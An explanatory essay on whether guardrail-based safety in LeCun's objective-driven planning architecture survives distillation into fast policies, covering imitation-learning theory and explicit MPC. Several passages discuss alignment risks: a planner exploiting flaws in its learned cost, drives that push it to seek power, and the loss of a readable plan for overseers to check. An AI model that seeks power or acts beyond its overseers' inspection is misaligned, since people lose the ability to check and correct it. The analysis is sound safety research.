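# Safety Guarantees When Planning Is Distilled into Fast Policies

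## Planning with guardrail costs, and how it is compiled into a fast policy

Objective-driven AI is a proposed design for autonomous machines. The machine predicts the outcomes of possible action sequences, then carries out the sequence with the lowest total cost. Some costs measure how far the task is from done. Others, called guardrail costs, penalize unsafe predicted states. Yann LeCun set out this architecture in 2022 and has argued since then that it makes AI systems safe by design.

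Searching for the lowest-cost actions is slow, so the machine also trains a neural network to imitate the results of its searches. This network, a fast policy, maps the current state directly to an action without searching, predicting consequences or computing the guardrail cost. Engineers call this training step distillation, the slow system the teacher, and the network the student.

A safety guarantee here is a statement that a constraint holds for every state in a specified set, or with a specified probability, under specified assumptions. LeCun's argument for such a guarantee depends on the guardrail costs, which the student policy never computes, so the argument has a gap when applied to the student.

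### The planner

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides an autonomous agent into six modules. A perception module turns the sensor reading $x$ into an estimate of the current state, $s_0 = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, $s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$. A cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. An actor proposes actions. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

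The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and does not change with training, while the critic is trained to estimate future intrinsic costs. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and attribute changes in the critic to outside influences such as culture and other people. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms, and the configurator sets the weights.

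Guardrails get only a passing mention in the 2022 paper, as terms inside the intrinsic cost. They are far more prominent in LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard. There a task objective measures how far the outcome is from the goal, while immutable guardrail objectives apply to every predicted state along the way. With the weights of the 2022 paper written in, the planner minimizes

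$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} w_i\,G_i(s_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, $G_i$ is the cost for breaking guardrail $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The world model predicts every $s_t$.

LeCun calls this search Mode-2, after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate thought. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module computes the total cost $J$. The actor then revises the sequence to reduce $J$, and the loop repeats until $J$ stops falling. If the model and the costs are smooth, the actor can revise the actions using the gradient of $J$ with respect to each one. Otherwise it needs another method, such as tree search. The machine carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the new state, and plans again.

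Control engineers know the procedure as model predictive control (MPC). Dawid and LeCun point out that the novelty is that the machine learns its world model. They also distinguish the design from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and observing the rewards. An objective-driven planner already has its cost function, so it can calculate the cost of a dangerous action without taking it.

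### From planner to policy

Mode-2 ties up the whole machine. The agent has one world model, which serves one task at a time, and every decision runs it over and over. LeCun's remedy is to learn from the results. The machine first plans in Mode-2 and records the optimal actions $\check a_0, \check a_1, \dots$ that come out. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy module $A_\theta$ to minimize

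$$\sum_t D\big(\check a_t,\; A_\theta(s_t)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two actions. In LeCun's word, this "compiles" the skill into a reactive policy. Other names for it are amortizing and distilling.

In Mode-1, the agent acts through the policy module alone. This takes a single pass through a network, and an agent can run several policy modules at once, each for its own set of tasks. The cost module still computes the cost of the current state and stores it for later training. The agent may also run the world model one step ahead and correct the model against what happens next. Neither calculation affects the action, so a guardrail cost in Mode-1 is recorded but does not constrain what the agent does.

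LeCun's policy module can also draft an action sequence, which Mode-2 then improves. This changes the safety question considerably because the guardrail costs still help pick the final action. The draft still matters, since a search that makes only small improvements tends to end near where it began, and a bad draft can leave it in a poor local minimum. A safety filter takes less computation and still keeps some check on the policy. It is a run-time component that examines each proposed action and changes it if it would break a constraint. Many filters use a barrier function, which is nonnegative when the state is safe, and keep the system safe by limiting how fast the function's value may fall.

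The robot experiments in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) show how slow planning can be without a compiled policy. The team trained a video model on more than a million hours of footage, then added a world model trained on under 62 hours of robot recordings. To choose each action for a robot arm, the planner samples 800 candidates, keeps the best and samples again around those, for ten rounds in total. This takes 16 seconds on a single high-end graphics card, even though the planner looks only one step ahead. A pick-and-place run lasts 18 steps, so moving a cup takes almost five minutes of planning. With a video-generation model in place of V-JEPA 2, each action took four minutes and a full run more than an hour.

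A 16-second delay is tolerable when moving a cup on a table, but a car at 50 km/h covers over 200 metres in that time. Assran and colleagues suggest more hardware and better search, which will cut the delay. They also suggest training a feed-forward policy using the world model's predictions to initialize the planner, which is the milder of LeCun's two uses for such a policy.

V-JEPA 2 tests only the planning half of the architecture. Its objective is the distance between the predicted state and an image of the goal, with no guardrail terms. The closest thing to a guardrail is a cap of about 13 cm on each movement, which the team imposed because the training data contained few large movements.

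### AlphaZero as the precedent

The best-known system to combine search with imitation is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss it as an example of search guided by a network, in which one component scores the possible moves so that the search explores only the promising ones, and another evaluates the positions the search reaches.

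The training loop works as follows. A network reads a position and outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. A tree search uses both to explore continuations, and it visits good moves more often than bad ones. The visit counts, turned into probabilities $\pi$, are nearly always a better guide to play than $p$ was. The program plays a whole game this way against itself and records the result $z$. It then trains the network to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$, by minimizing

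$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets. Student and teacher pull each other up.

AlphaZero's training repeats LeCun's compiling step, and it plainly works for skill, but it has limits as a model for safety. The search uses the exact rules of the game, whereas a robot has only a learned approximation of the world. AlphaZero's objective, winning, is also exactly what the designers wanted. The program keeps its search when it plays, not only during training. And it never relies on imitation for its one hard constraint, that moves must be legal. A network trained on millions of legal games would rarely propose an illegal move, but the program still sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before the search uses the network's output.

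### What LeCun claims

The Harvard slides list among their aims for future systems that they be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Near the end, the slides state that guardrail objectives "can make them safe by construction". LeCun repeated the first phrase in a Paris talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

Developers fine-tune large language models by training them further on examples of good answers, but LeCun thinks this can never cover everything users will ask. In the conversation with Manyika, he describes a long tail of prompts outside the training set, where a model that had looked smart produces nonsense. An objective-driven system, by contrast, has to minimize its objectives, including the guardrail costs, every time it acts, so the guardrails still apply in new situations.

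This argument is reasonable for the planner (Mode-2), where the phrase "by design, not by fine-tuning" applies. It does not apply to the compiled policy (Mode-1), which is a network trained on examples of good behavior. Those examples come from a planner instead of human experts, which may make them better and certainly makes them easier to obtain, but the training method is the same one LeCun considers inadequate in language models.

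LeCun, who now chairs AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over a billion dollars to build world models, still argues that AI systems need prediction. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that a system that cannot predict the consequences of its actions has a very bad way of producing them, and added, "In fact, it might be dangerous." He was talking about today's AI agents, but a Mode-1 policy also acts without predicting anything. One defense is that the planner already made the predictions when it produced the training data, which is fair for states close to the ones the planner visited.

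LeCun is relaxed about AI risk in general. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the year's incidents with rogue AI agents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes and poor oversight. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). At the same event he conceded that developers can also fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. That is milder than the 2024 slides, which call such models uncontrollable. These remarks treat safety as an engineering problem, so his case depends on what exactly the architecture guarantees.

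### What the planner's own guarantee needs

Distillation can only pass on what the teacher has. Before anyone copies it, the planner needs four things for its guardrails to hold.

The cost has to measure the right thing. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable machine controllable or kind. Some of LeCun's suggested drives, such as hunger and curiosity, would give the machine reasons to seek power over its surroundings. A learned score for human happiness would have to judge situations unlike any in its training data, and the planner's search for low cost would lead it to the cases where the score is wrong. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes extra modules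 on the cost side, but concedes that the architecture is "not provably safe" and says the same of most rival approaches. This dispute is about the cost module, so it would remain even if the machine always planned and never compiled its planning into a policy.

The planning horizon creates another version of the same problem, because the guardrail terms in $J$ cover only the next $T$ steps. A car heading for a wall breaks no rule until it hits, so a planner that looks half a second ahead will detect the collision too late for braking to prevent it. The critic is supposed to account for what happens after those $T$ steps, but it is a learned estimate, so a guarantee that depends on it is no longer hard-wired.

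The world model has to be accurate because the planner checks the guardrails against predicted states. In one V-JEPA 2 test, the movement with the lowest predicted cost was about half as long as the one that would have reached the goal. The arm could correct for this at the next step, but a later correction is not enough when a guardrail must never be broken. Assran and colleagues also report that errors accumulate as predictions run further ahead, so a longer horizon helps in one respect but relies on less accurate predictions. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem.

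Under uncertainty, the slides allow the planner to prepare for the worst case or the average case. If it plans for the average case, a collision with a probability of one in a thousand adds only a thousandth of its cost to the total, so a decent gain on the task can outweigh it.

The search has to find the lowest-cost plan, or at least one that breaks no guardrail. LeCun acknowledges in the 2022 paper that this optimization may be very difficult in practice, especially when actions are discrete or when small changes in action cause jumps in cost. V-JEPA 2's planner can fail in a subtler way because it returns the mean of the distribution it has been sampling from. If half of the good samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean runs into it. Repeated rounds of sampling usually settle on one side, but this isn't guaranteed.

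Last, the guardrail has to win against the task. A hard constraint forbids unsafe states outright. LeCun's objective is a weighted sum, so it puts a price on them, and whether the price is high enough depends on the arithmetic. Take a cart on a track with its goal at 2 metres and a line at 1 metre that it must not cross. Let the task cost be $(x-2)^2$, where $x$ is the place where the cart stops. Suppose the guardrail cost is the squared overshoot, $w(x-1)^2$ for any $x$ beyond 1. The total is lowest at

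$$x = 1 + \frac{1}{1+w}$$

The cart stops 10 cm past the line with a weight of 9 and 1 cm past it with a weight of 99, and no finite weight keeps it behind the line.

A penalty proportional to the overshoot, $w(x-1)$, works better. Any weight of 2 or more stops the cart exactly at the line. If the goal moves to 5 metres, however, the required weight rises to 8, and a cart with the old weight of 2 rolls on to the 4-metre mark. So a weight that is safe for one task can fail badly for the next, and the configurator is meant to switch the machine between tasks. The slides call the guardrail terms immutable, but in the 2022 paper the configurator adjusts the weights of the intrinsic cost, and a guardrail isn't really fixed if its weight can change, even when its formula can't.

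These problems don't rule out a safety guarantee. Engineers build MPC systems with hard constraints, well-tested models and known error bounds, and these can have a real guarantee, though it applies to the planner itself.

### Three properties to keep or lose

"Safe by design" covers several properties that a planner has and a fast policy might lack. The three most important are that the machine satisfies its constraints, that people can inspect the reasons for an action, and that people can change the behavior by changing a guardrail. A distilled policy can keep one of these properties and lose the others, so testing for one provides little evidence about the rest.

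Whether a policy satisfies a constraint depends on the closed loop, in which the policy and its environment run together and each action changes the states that follow. In the cart example with the proportional penalty and a sufficient weight, the planner stops the cart exactly at the line. This leaves a safety margin of zero, where the safety margin is how far a trajectory stays from violating a constraint. A student that copies this to within 2 cm is an excellent imitator by the measure $D$, but the cart crosses the line whenever the error is forward. The training objective penalizes a 2 cm error equally in either direction. Errors also carry the student into states that the planner never visited and that the training data may not contain. How far this distribution shift can weaken a guarantee is a question for theory. A fast policy can still satisfy every constraint, and one that reproduces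 the planner's actions exactly is as safe as the planner.

Even such a perfect copy would lose the planner's inspectable reasons. A planner leaves a record of the states it predicted, the cost of each, and the alternatives that came out worse. The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* counts this as a main advantage of the architecture, because an overseer could check a plan for catastrophic states before the machine acts. The post mentions that the planner can optionally be distilled into a policy network, but its safety discussion assumes that there is a plan to read. A comment below the post argues that decoding a world model's predicted state may be hard, but decoding a policy network's aims from its activations would be much harder. The reply to Byrnes also depends on having a plan. It proposes a module that raises an alarm when self-interested cost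 terms drive a plan unusually strongly, but Mode-1 produces no plan whose costs the module could break down.

An overseer could later run the planner from the same state and read the reasons for what it would have done. Those reasons explain the student's action only as far as the student and planner agree, and the cases that call for an explanation are mostly the ones where they disagree. The forum post also raises a concern about the planner itself. If engineers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator may start to learn policies of its own, and the written plan would then no longer fully explain the planner's behavior.

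The ability to change a guardrail is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose the safety team moves the cart's line from 1 metre to 80 cm. The planner applies the new limit at its next step, because it recomputes the cost each time. The student keeps stopping at 1 metre until someone runs the planner under the new cost, collects new actions and retrains the network. A designer can reduce this problem by making the guardrail setting an input to the policy, and LeCun's configurator adjusts the policy module for each task. The student would then respond to the settings covered in its training, but there would be no assurance about how it handles others.

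In his 2022 paper, LeCun prefers specifying an objective to programming a behavior, because an agent with an objective can adapt to unexpected conditions that can invalidate a fixed behavior. He also insists that training must not alter the intrinsic cost, so that the agent cannot drift toward bad behavior. But the policy module is trainable by definition, and once it acts alone, freezing the cost module does not stop it from drifting.

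## Theory: when a copied policy inherits its planner's safety

A student policy inherits its teacher's safety if the teacher's trajectory stays farther from danger than the student's trajectory deviates from it. Distillation does not directly measure the student's deviation or the teacher's distance from danger.

### What the imitation loss leaves out

Engineers usually train the student to minimize the average squared difference between its actions and the teacher's. With $\pi$ for the teacher, $\hat\pi_\theta$ for the student and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ for the states in the training data, the loss is

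$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\hat\pi_\theta(s_i)-\pi(s_i)\big\|^2$$

*Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) uses this loss to copy an MPC controller. Karg and Lucia choose states at random, solve the planner's optimization problem at each one, and fit a network to the first action of each solution. LeCun's compiling loss has the same form but uses a general distance $D$ and states from the planner's own runs.

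The formula does not include the guardrail costs $G_i$. They affect the student only through $\pi(s_i)$, because the planner took them into account when choosing that action. An error toward an obstacle therefore counts the same as an equal error away from it, as with the cart and its line.

Averaging the loss can also hide large errors. A mean squared loss of 0.0001 could mean an error of 0.01 in every state, or an error of 1 in one state out of 10,000 and perfect imitation in the rest. The second case is much worse if that one state is right beside an obstacle. A guarantee covers every state in a set, so it needs a limit on the largest error, which a low average over samples does not provide.

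### The margin condition

If such a limit does exist, and the student's action is never more than $e$ away from the teacher's, how far apart can their trajectories drift?

Let the environment move from state $x$ to state $F(x,u)$ when the machine takes action $u$. Start the teacher and the student in the same state, and call their states after $t$ steps $x_t$ and $y_t$. The gap after the next step splits into two parts:

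$$x_{t+1}-y_{t+1}=\big[F(x_t,\pi(x_t))-F(y_t,\pi(y_t))\big]+\big[F(y_t,\pi(y_t))-F(y_t,\hat\pi(y_t))\big]$$

The first bracket compares the teacher with itself, acting from two different states. If one step multiplies state differences by at most $a$, this part is at most $a$ times the current gap. The second bracket compares the teacher with the student in the same state. If an action error moves the next state by at most $L$ times its size, this part is at most $Le$. The gap therefore starts at zero, and each step multiplies it by at most $a$ and adds at most $Le$. After $t$ steps,

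$$\|x_t-y_t\|\;\le\;L\,e\,\big(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{t-1}\big)$$

The teacher's guarantee carries over to the student only if the teacher's safety margin exceeds the effect of this drift at every step. When the margin is the distance to an obstacle, the teacher's clearance must be larger than the drift. If the constraint function changes faster than distance does, the required margin grows proportionally. A student that fails this condition may still be safe, perhaps because its errors point away from the obstacle, but this argument can't prove it.

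The growth factor $a$ matters far more than the other quantities. The limits below are for $L=1$ and an action error of at most 0.01.

| Growth factor $a$ | Drift after 10 steps | Drift after 50 steps | Largest $e$ that keeps the 50-step drift within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 0.00009 |

With $a=0.9$, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the drift never exceeds 0.10. With $a=1.1$, it exceeds 0.10 at the eighth step, and keeping it within 0.10 for all 50 steps would require the student's imitation error to be more than a hundred times smaller.

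*SD-DPC* (Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, 2026) proves a more general version that also allows for an inaccurate model. If the model's prediction is off by up to $\delta$ at each step, $Le+\delta$ replaces $Le$, so the same growth factor multiplies both kinds of error. A planner with a learned world model needs this version.

Estimating $a$ is harder than using it. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa add the environment's sensitivity to the state to the policy's sensitivity, and they warn that the result is typically above 1 and therefore conservative over long runs. For example, if the next state is $x+u$ and the teacher chooses $u=-0.5x$, the closed loop halves the difference between any two states at each step. The true $a$ is therefore 0.5, and an error of 0.01 per step never produces a drift above 0.02. The additive estimate ignores that the policy's corrections shrink the difference, so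 it gives $a=1.5$ and a 50-step drift of more than ten million. A safe student can easily fail a certificate based on such an overestimate.

The second bracket measures the student's error at $y_t$, a state the student reached, but the training data come from states the teacher reached. The derivation also works with the roles of student and teacher swapped. The error is then measured only at the teacher's states, where the data are, but $a$ describes the student's closed loop instead of the teacher's. So a designer has to know either how the student errs away from the data or whether the student's closed loop damps disturbances, and a low training loss doesn't establish either.

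### Why a good planner leaves little room

Optimization tends to use up whatever margin the constraints allow. Suppose a robot has to get around a pillar with a radius of 1 metre, starting and finishing 2 metres from its center on opposite sides. The shortest path runs straight to the pillar, follows its surface partway around, and leaves in another straight line. Each centimetre of clearance would add about a centimetre to the path. If the guardrail cost is zero until the robot touches the pillar, clearance makes the path longer without reducing that cost, so the planner leaves none.

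Margins can be wide where the task doesn't pull the robot toward a constraint, but the constraint doesn't affect the plan in those states. Where the constraint does change the plan, the optimal plan usually runs right up against it, leaving little margin. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa also found little margin in practice when they measured a near-optimal teacher's clearance around an obstacle.

A designer can restore the margin by making the teacher plan around a pillar larger than the real one. If the units in the table are metres, a student with $a=0.9$ needs 10 cm of extra clearance, which lengthens the robot's path by about 10 cm. A student with $a=1.1$ needs 11.6 metres, which is more than most rooms have.

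### Distribution shift and its repair

When the student's own closed loop carries it away from the data, its error can grow from step to step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard result for how bad this gets. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the student picks a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Let a run last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

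$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)+T^2\varepsilon$$

To apply this bound to safety, we can assign a penalty of 1 to each step that violates a guardrail and assume the planner never violates it. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, the student has at most a 10% chance of ever departing from the teacher. If it departs, it may reach states unlike any in its training data and violate the guardrail for up to 100 steps. The expected number of violating steps is therefore at most 10, and doubling the length of the run quadruples this limit. The bound is tight because in some problems the total penalty under plain imitation does grow with the square of the horizon.

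When a safety constraint must never be violated, only the first violation matters. The probability that one occurs in a run of $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. This bound grows linearly with the length of the run rather than quadratically, but it can still be large for a machine that runs all day, which takes many steps.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gets training data from the states the student visits. The student first trains on runs produced by the teacher. Then the student acts, and the teacher labels each visited state with the action it would have taken there. The student retrains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the teacher may take some of the actions itself, so that a poorly trained student doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.

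One of their tests comes close to LeCun's compiling step. The teacher was a near-optimal planner for the video game *Super Mario Bros.* that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of future actions. The student saw only features of the game's image and chose which buttons to press. Under plain imitation, Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data contained no examples of what to do right next to one, and more data from the planner did not help. With DAgger, the student got stuck in the early rounds, was given the planner's actions for those positions, and learned to get out. After 20 rounds, it covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, where each stage was roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

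In a kart-racing game with a human teacher, plain imitation also stopped improving as data accumulated, because good laps are much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. However, the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the road, and a physical robot has no such reset when it fails during data collection.

The guarantee for DAgger reflects this. With enough rounds, some student in the sequence satisfies

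$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+\text{a constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on all the states the students visited, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the total cost grows only linearly with $T$, but if one wrong action sends the robot off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. Because $J$ is an expected cost, even a small value allows an occasional violation.

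A planner suits DAgger better than a human teacher because it can label any state at any time. At 16 seconds per action, V-JEPA 2's planner would take about 22 hours to label the 5,000 states that Ross and colleagues collected in each round of the Mario test. The labeling is slow, but it happens before deployment. The labels are only as good as the world model's predictions in the unusual states a half-trained student reaches.

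### Exponential growth with continuous actions

In the bounds above, every disagreement counts as a full error. This makes sense in a game with a few buttons, and for some such problems researchers have removed the dependence on the horizon by changing the loss. But a robot's steering angle is a real number. A student that outputs 0.3001 instead of 0.3 counts as disagreeing, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 even for an excellent student, and the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ becomes useless.

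Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this is a real difficulty and not just a weakness of the older proof. They construct a family of control problems that look easy. The environment is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, both when the machine does nothing and when the teacher is in control. The teacher is deterministic, and its action changes smoothly with the state. The student learns from $n$ recorded runs without knowing the dynamics, and it has no further contact with the environment or the teacher. An algorithm can then reach an error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the teacher's states, where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Yet for any learning algorithm that returns a smooth, deterministic student, some problem in the family makes the cost over $H$ steps exceed the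 teacher's by at least a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\;c\}$$

The ceiling $c$ depends on how smooth the student is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result also covers students with random noise that is the same in every state, and offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm knows the task's costs but learns only from recorded data.

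The proof uses two possible worlds that produce identical recordings. In both, the teacher's runs show how to react to disturbances in one direction but contain no disturbances in a second direction. Matching the teacher in the first direction cancels a coupling that would otherwise help stabilize the system. Stability in the second direction then depends on the student's own reaction there, $k$. With one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies a small deviation by $1.5+k$ in one world and by $-0.875+k$ in the other. These two numbers are always 2.375 apart, so they can't both lie between $-1$ and $1$, and deviations grow in at least one world whatever $k$ the student learns.

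In simulations of this construction, the student's error on held-out data fell during training while its closed-loop performance worsened. Random noise performed better than every policy trained on the data.

This is a worst-case theorem about specially built problems, and most robots won't meet that worst case. Its assumptions also allow several exceptions, of which knowledge of the dynamics is the most useful for a distilled planner. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a designer who knows the true dynamics can accept only students that stabilize the system, and so avoid the exponential growth. A planner comes with a world model, and a designer can query it again. The theorem therefore applies fully only when the designer uses nothing but recordings of the planner's runs, as in the simplest form of compiling. A learned world model gives partial knowledge of the dynamics, which helps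 if the model is accurate enough to distinguish the two worlds.

Better data can also keep the error from growing exponentially. Ordinary imitation works if the teacher's runs are spread over all directions of the state space, for example because the designer adds small random disturbances while recording. This holds even when the environment is unstable without control, provided the teacher stabilizes it. Without such data, imitation does worse in unstable environments than in stable ones. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then double at every step, up to a limit, for any kind of student and any learning algorithm that uses only recorded runs.

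It also helps to change the student so that it commits to a block of several actions before it looks at the state again, which is called action chunking. In the stable construction, errors did not build up exponentially under chunking, because the environment damped them while each block ran. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up on both chunking and wider data as remedies. Chunking also creates a safety risk, since the machine can't react to a pedestrian who steps out until the current block of actions ends.

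The theorem also need not hold for policies with memory, abrupt changes or randomness that depends on the state. In one example from Simchowitz and colleagues, the student must keep a single number near zero without knowing which way to push it, so it guesses at random. A correct guess removes the deviation completely, and a wrong one roughly doubles it. The deviation has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten steps, but if it does and the environment's own growth factor is 1.1, it is then about 2,700 times its original size. With costs capped at 1, the expected cost stays modest. A guardrail has no such cap, so a fix that improves average performance by concentrating the damage in rare runs may do little for a safety guarantee.

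### Passing an obstacle on either side

Much of the argument so far has assumed that the teacher's action changes gradually with the state, but near an obstacle, an optimal planner's action often changes abruptly. For example, suppose a car that cannot stop is approaching a post in the middle of a wide road at constant speed. If the car is slightly left of center, the optimal plan is to pass the post on the left, and if it is slightly right of center, the optimal plan is to pass on the right. Both plans avoid the post, but any plan halfway between them hits it.

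Squared error pushes the student toward that halfway point. Suppose the data for nearly identical positions contain hard left ($-1$) and hard right ($+1$) equally often. A student that always goes right has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. A student that drives straight ahead and hits the post has an average of 1, the lowest of any steering command.

Cleaner data only reduce the problem. Even if the planner always goes left from the left half of the road and right from the right half, an ordinary network computes a continuous function, so its steering passes through every value between $-1$ and $+1$. If clearing the post takes a steering value of at least 0.5 in either direction, and the network's output changes by at most 100 per metre of sideways position, the steering is too weak in a strip at least 1 cm wide. A steeper network narrows this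 strip but never removes it, and it also raises the growth factor $a$ when $a$ describes the student's loop.

DAgger cannot remove the strip either. Under any continuous, deterministic policy, the car's sideways position when it reaches the post depends continuously on where it started. If the car passes on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, it hits the post from some position in between. So no such policy can be guaranteed safe from every start unless it always passes on the same side or the car can brake.

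Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, avoid averaging by changing how the policy produces its action. Their network takes an observation $o$ and a candidate action $u$ and returns a single number, an energy $E_\theta(o,u)$. Training lowers the energy of the demonstrated actions and raises it for randomly generated alternatives. When the robot acts, it searches for

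$$\hat u=\arg\min_{u}E_\theta(o,u)$$

At the post, the energy can have one valley at hard left and another at hard right. A small change in position can switch which valley is deeper, so the chosen action jumps even though the energy changes smoothly. Florence and colleagues prove that a continuous energy can represent such jumps and ties, and that an approximate energy returns an action close to the teacher's graph, the set of all matching pairs of observations and actions. Near a jump, the policy may therefore choose an action that suits a neighboring position, such as going left where the planner would narrowly have chosen right. At the post, this is harmless and much better than going straight.

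The energy-based policy did much better than the ordinary network in tests with a real robot arm, where each method had 60 trials per task. When pushing a block into a slot with 1 mm of tolerance, the energy-based policy succeeded 83% of the time and the ordinary network 7%. When pushing two blocks into two targets in either order, they succeeded 88% and 55% of the time, respectively. Results on standard simulated benchmarks were more mixed. All these tests measured task success, not collisions, so they support the claim about sharp decisions but provide little evidence about guardrails.

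An energy-based policy searches at run time, but it is still not a planner with guardrails, because it has no world model to predict where an action leads and its energy measures only how much the action resembles the demonstrations. The energy in LeCun's cost module instead measures how bad a predicted state is. The search also loses some of the speed that distillation was meant to gain, although Florence and colleagues ran their robot in real time with five camera images a second.

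Generative policies solve the same problem by sampling. A diffusion policy, for instance, refines random numbers into an action over several steps, so it can return hard left one time and hard right another. For driving, *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) contrasts conventional cloning, which fits a distribution with a single peak, with an energy-based policy, which can represent several good actions for the same camera image. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies also did better than ordinary networks in their smooth construction, where the teacher had only one good action. But sampling leaves some chance of an action from between the peaks, and a policy that samples afresh at each step may go left and then switch to right. To guarantee safety, the designer would have to bound the probability of such runs,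 and a low average loss does not provide that bound.

### A case where an exact copy exists

A network can perfectly copy an MPC planner if the environment is linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, the costs are quadratic, and the constraints are linear inequalities. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad et al., 2000) showed that the MPC law, which maps each state to the planner's first action, is then piecewise linear and continuous. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) gave an algorithm that computes this law in advance. The machine can then look up the right formula instead of solving an optimization problem, and it keeps all of the planner's stability and performance properties.

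Each piece is a region of the state space where the same set of constraints limits the optimal plan. Within that region, the action is an affine function of the state, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. The formula changes only when the set of constraints changes, and neighboring formulas agree at the border, so the action never jumps and the problem at the post does not arise.

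A ReLU network is a natural match because each of its units outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, whichever is larger. Suppose the planner's action is $-2x$, cut off at $-1$ and $+1$ by the limits of the motor. Two units reproduce it exactly:

$$u=1-\max(0,\,2x+1)+\max(0,\,2x-1)$$

Karg and Lucia prove that this works in general. Each component of the action is the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions, each of which is the maximum of several affine functions. A network can compute such a maximum with one layer per affine function and a width one greater than the number of state variables. A complete copy therefore takes two networks per action component. Its action error is zero, so the drift is zero for any $a$ and the student needs no extra margin.

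The number of regions can grow exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of constraints. A plan of 10 steps with 4 constraints per step has 40 constraints, each of which can be active or inactive, so there are about a trillion combinations. Most never occur, but enough can occur to make a lookup table impractical for large problems. Karg and Lucia's exact network also gets deeper as the number of pieces grows. They show that the number of regions a network can represent rises exponentially with its number of layers, while its memory rises only linearly. This makes good compact approximations plausible but doesn't ensure that a compact network can match a particular planner's regions.

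Training must also find the right weights. In Karg and Lucia's small example, which has two state variables, a one-step horizon and five regions, they trained two networks of the predicted size on 1,000 samples each. They counted the networks as exact once the largest error was below 0.001. For bigger problems, they use an approximation, warn that its output may break the constraints, and suggest correcting each action at run time or validating the finished policy statistically. In *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, a review of the field, Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude that the copy loses the planner's guarantees unless the designer chose a method that preserves them.

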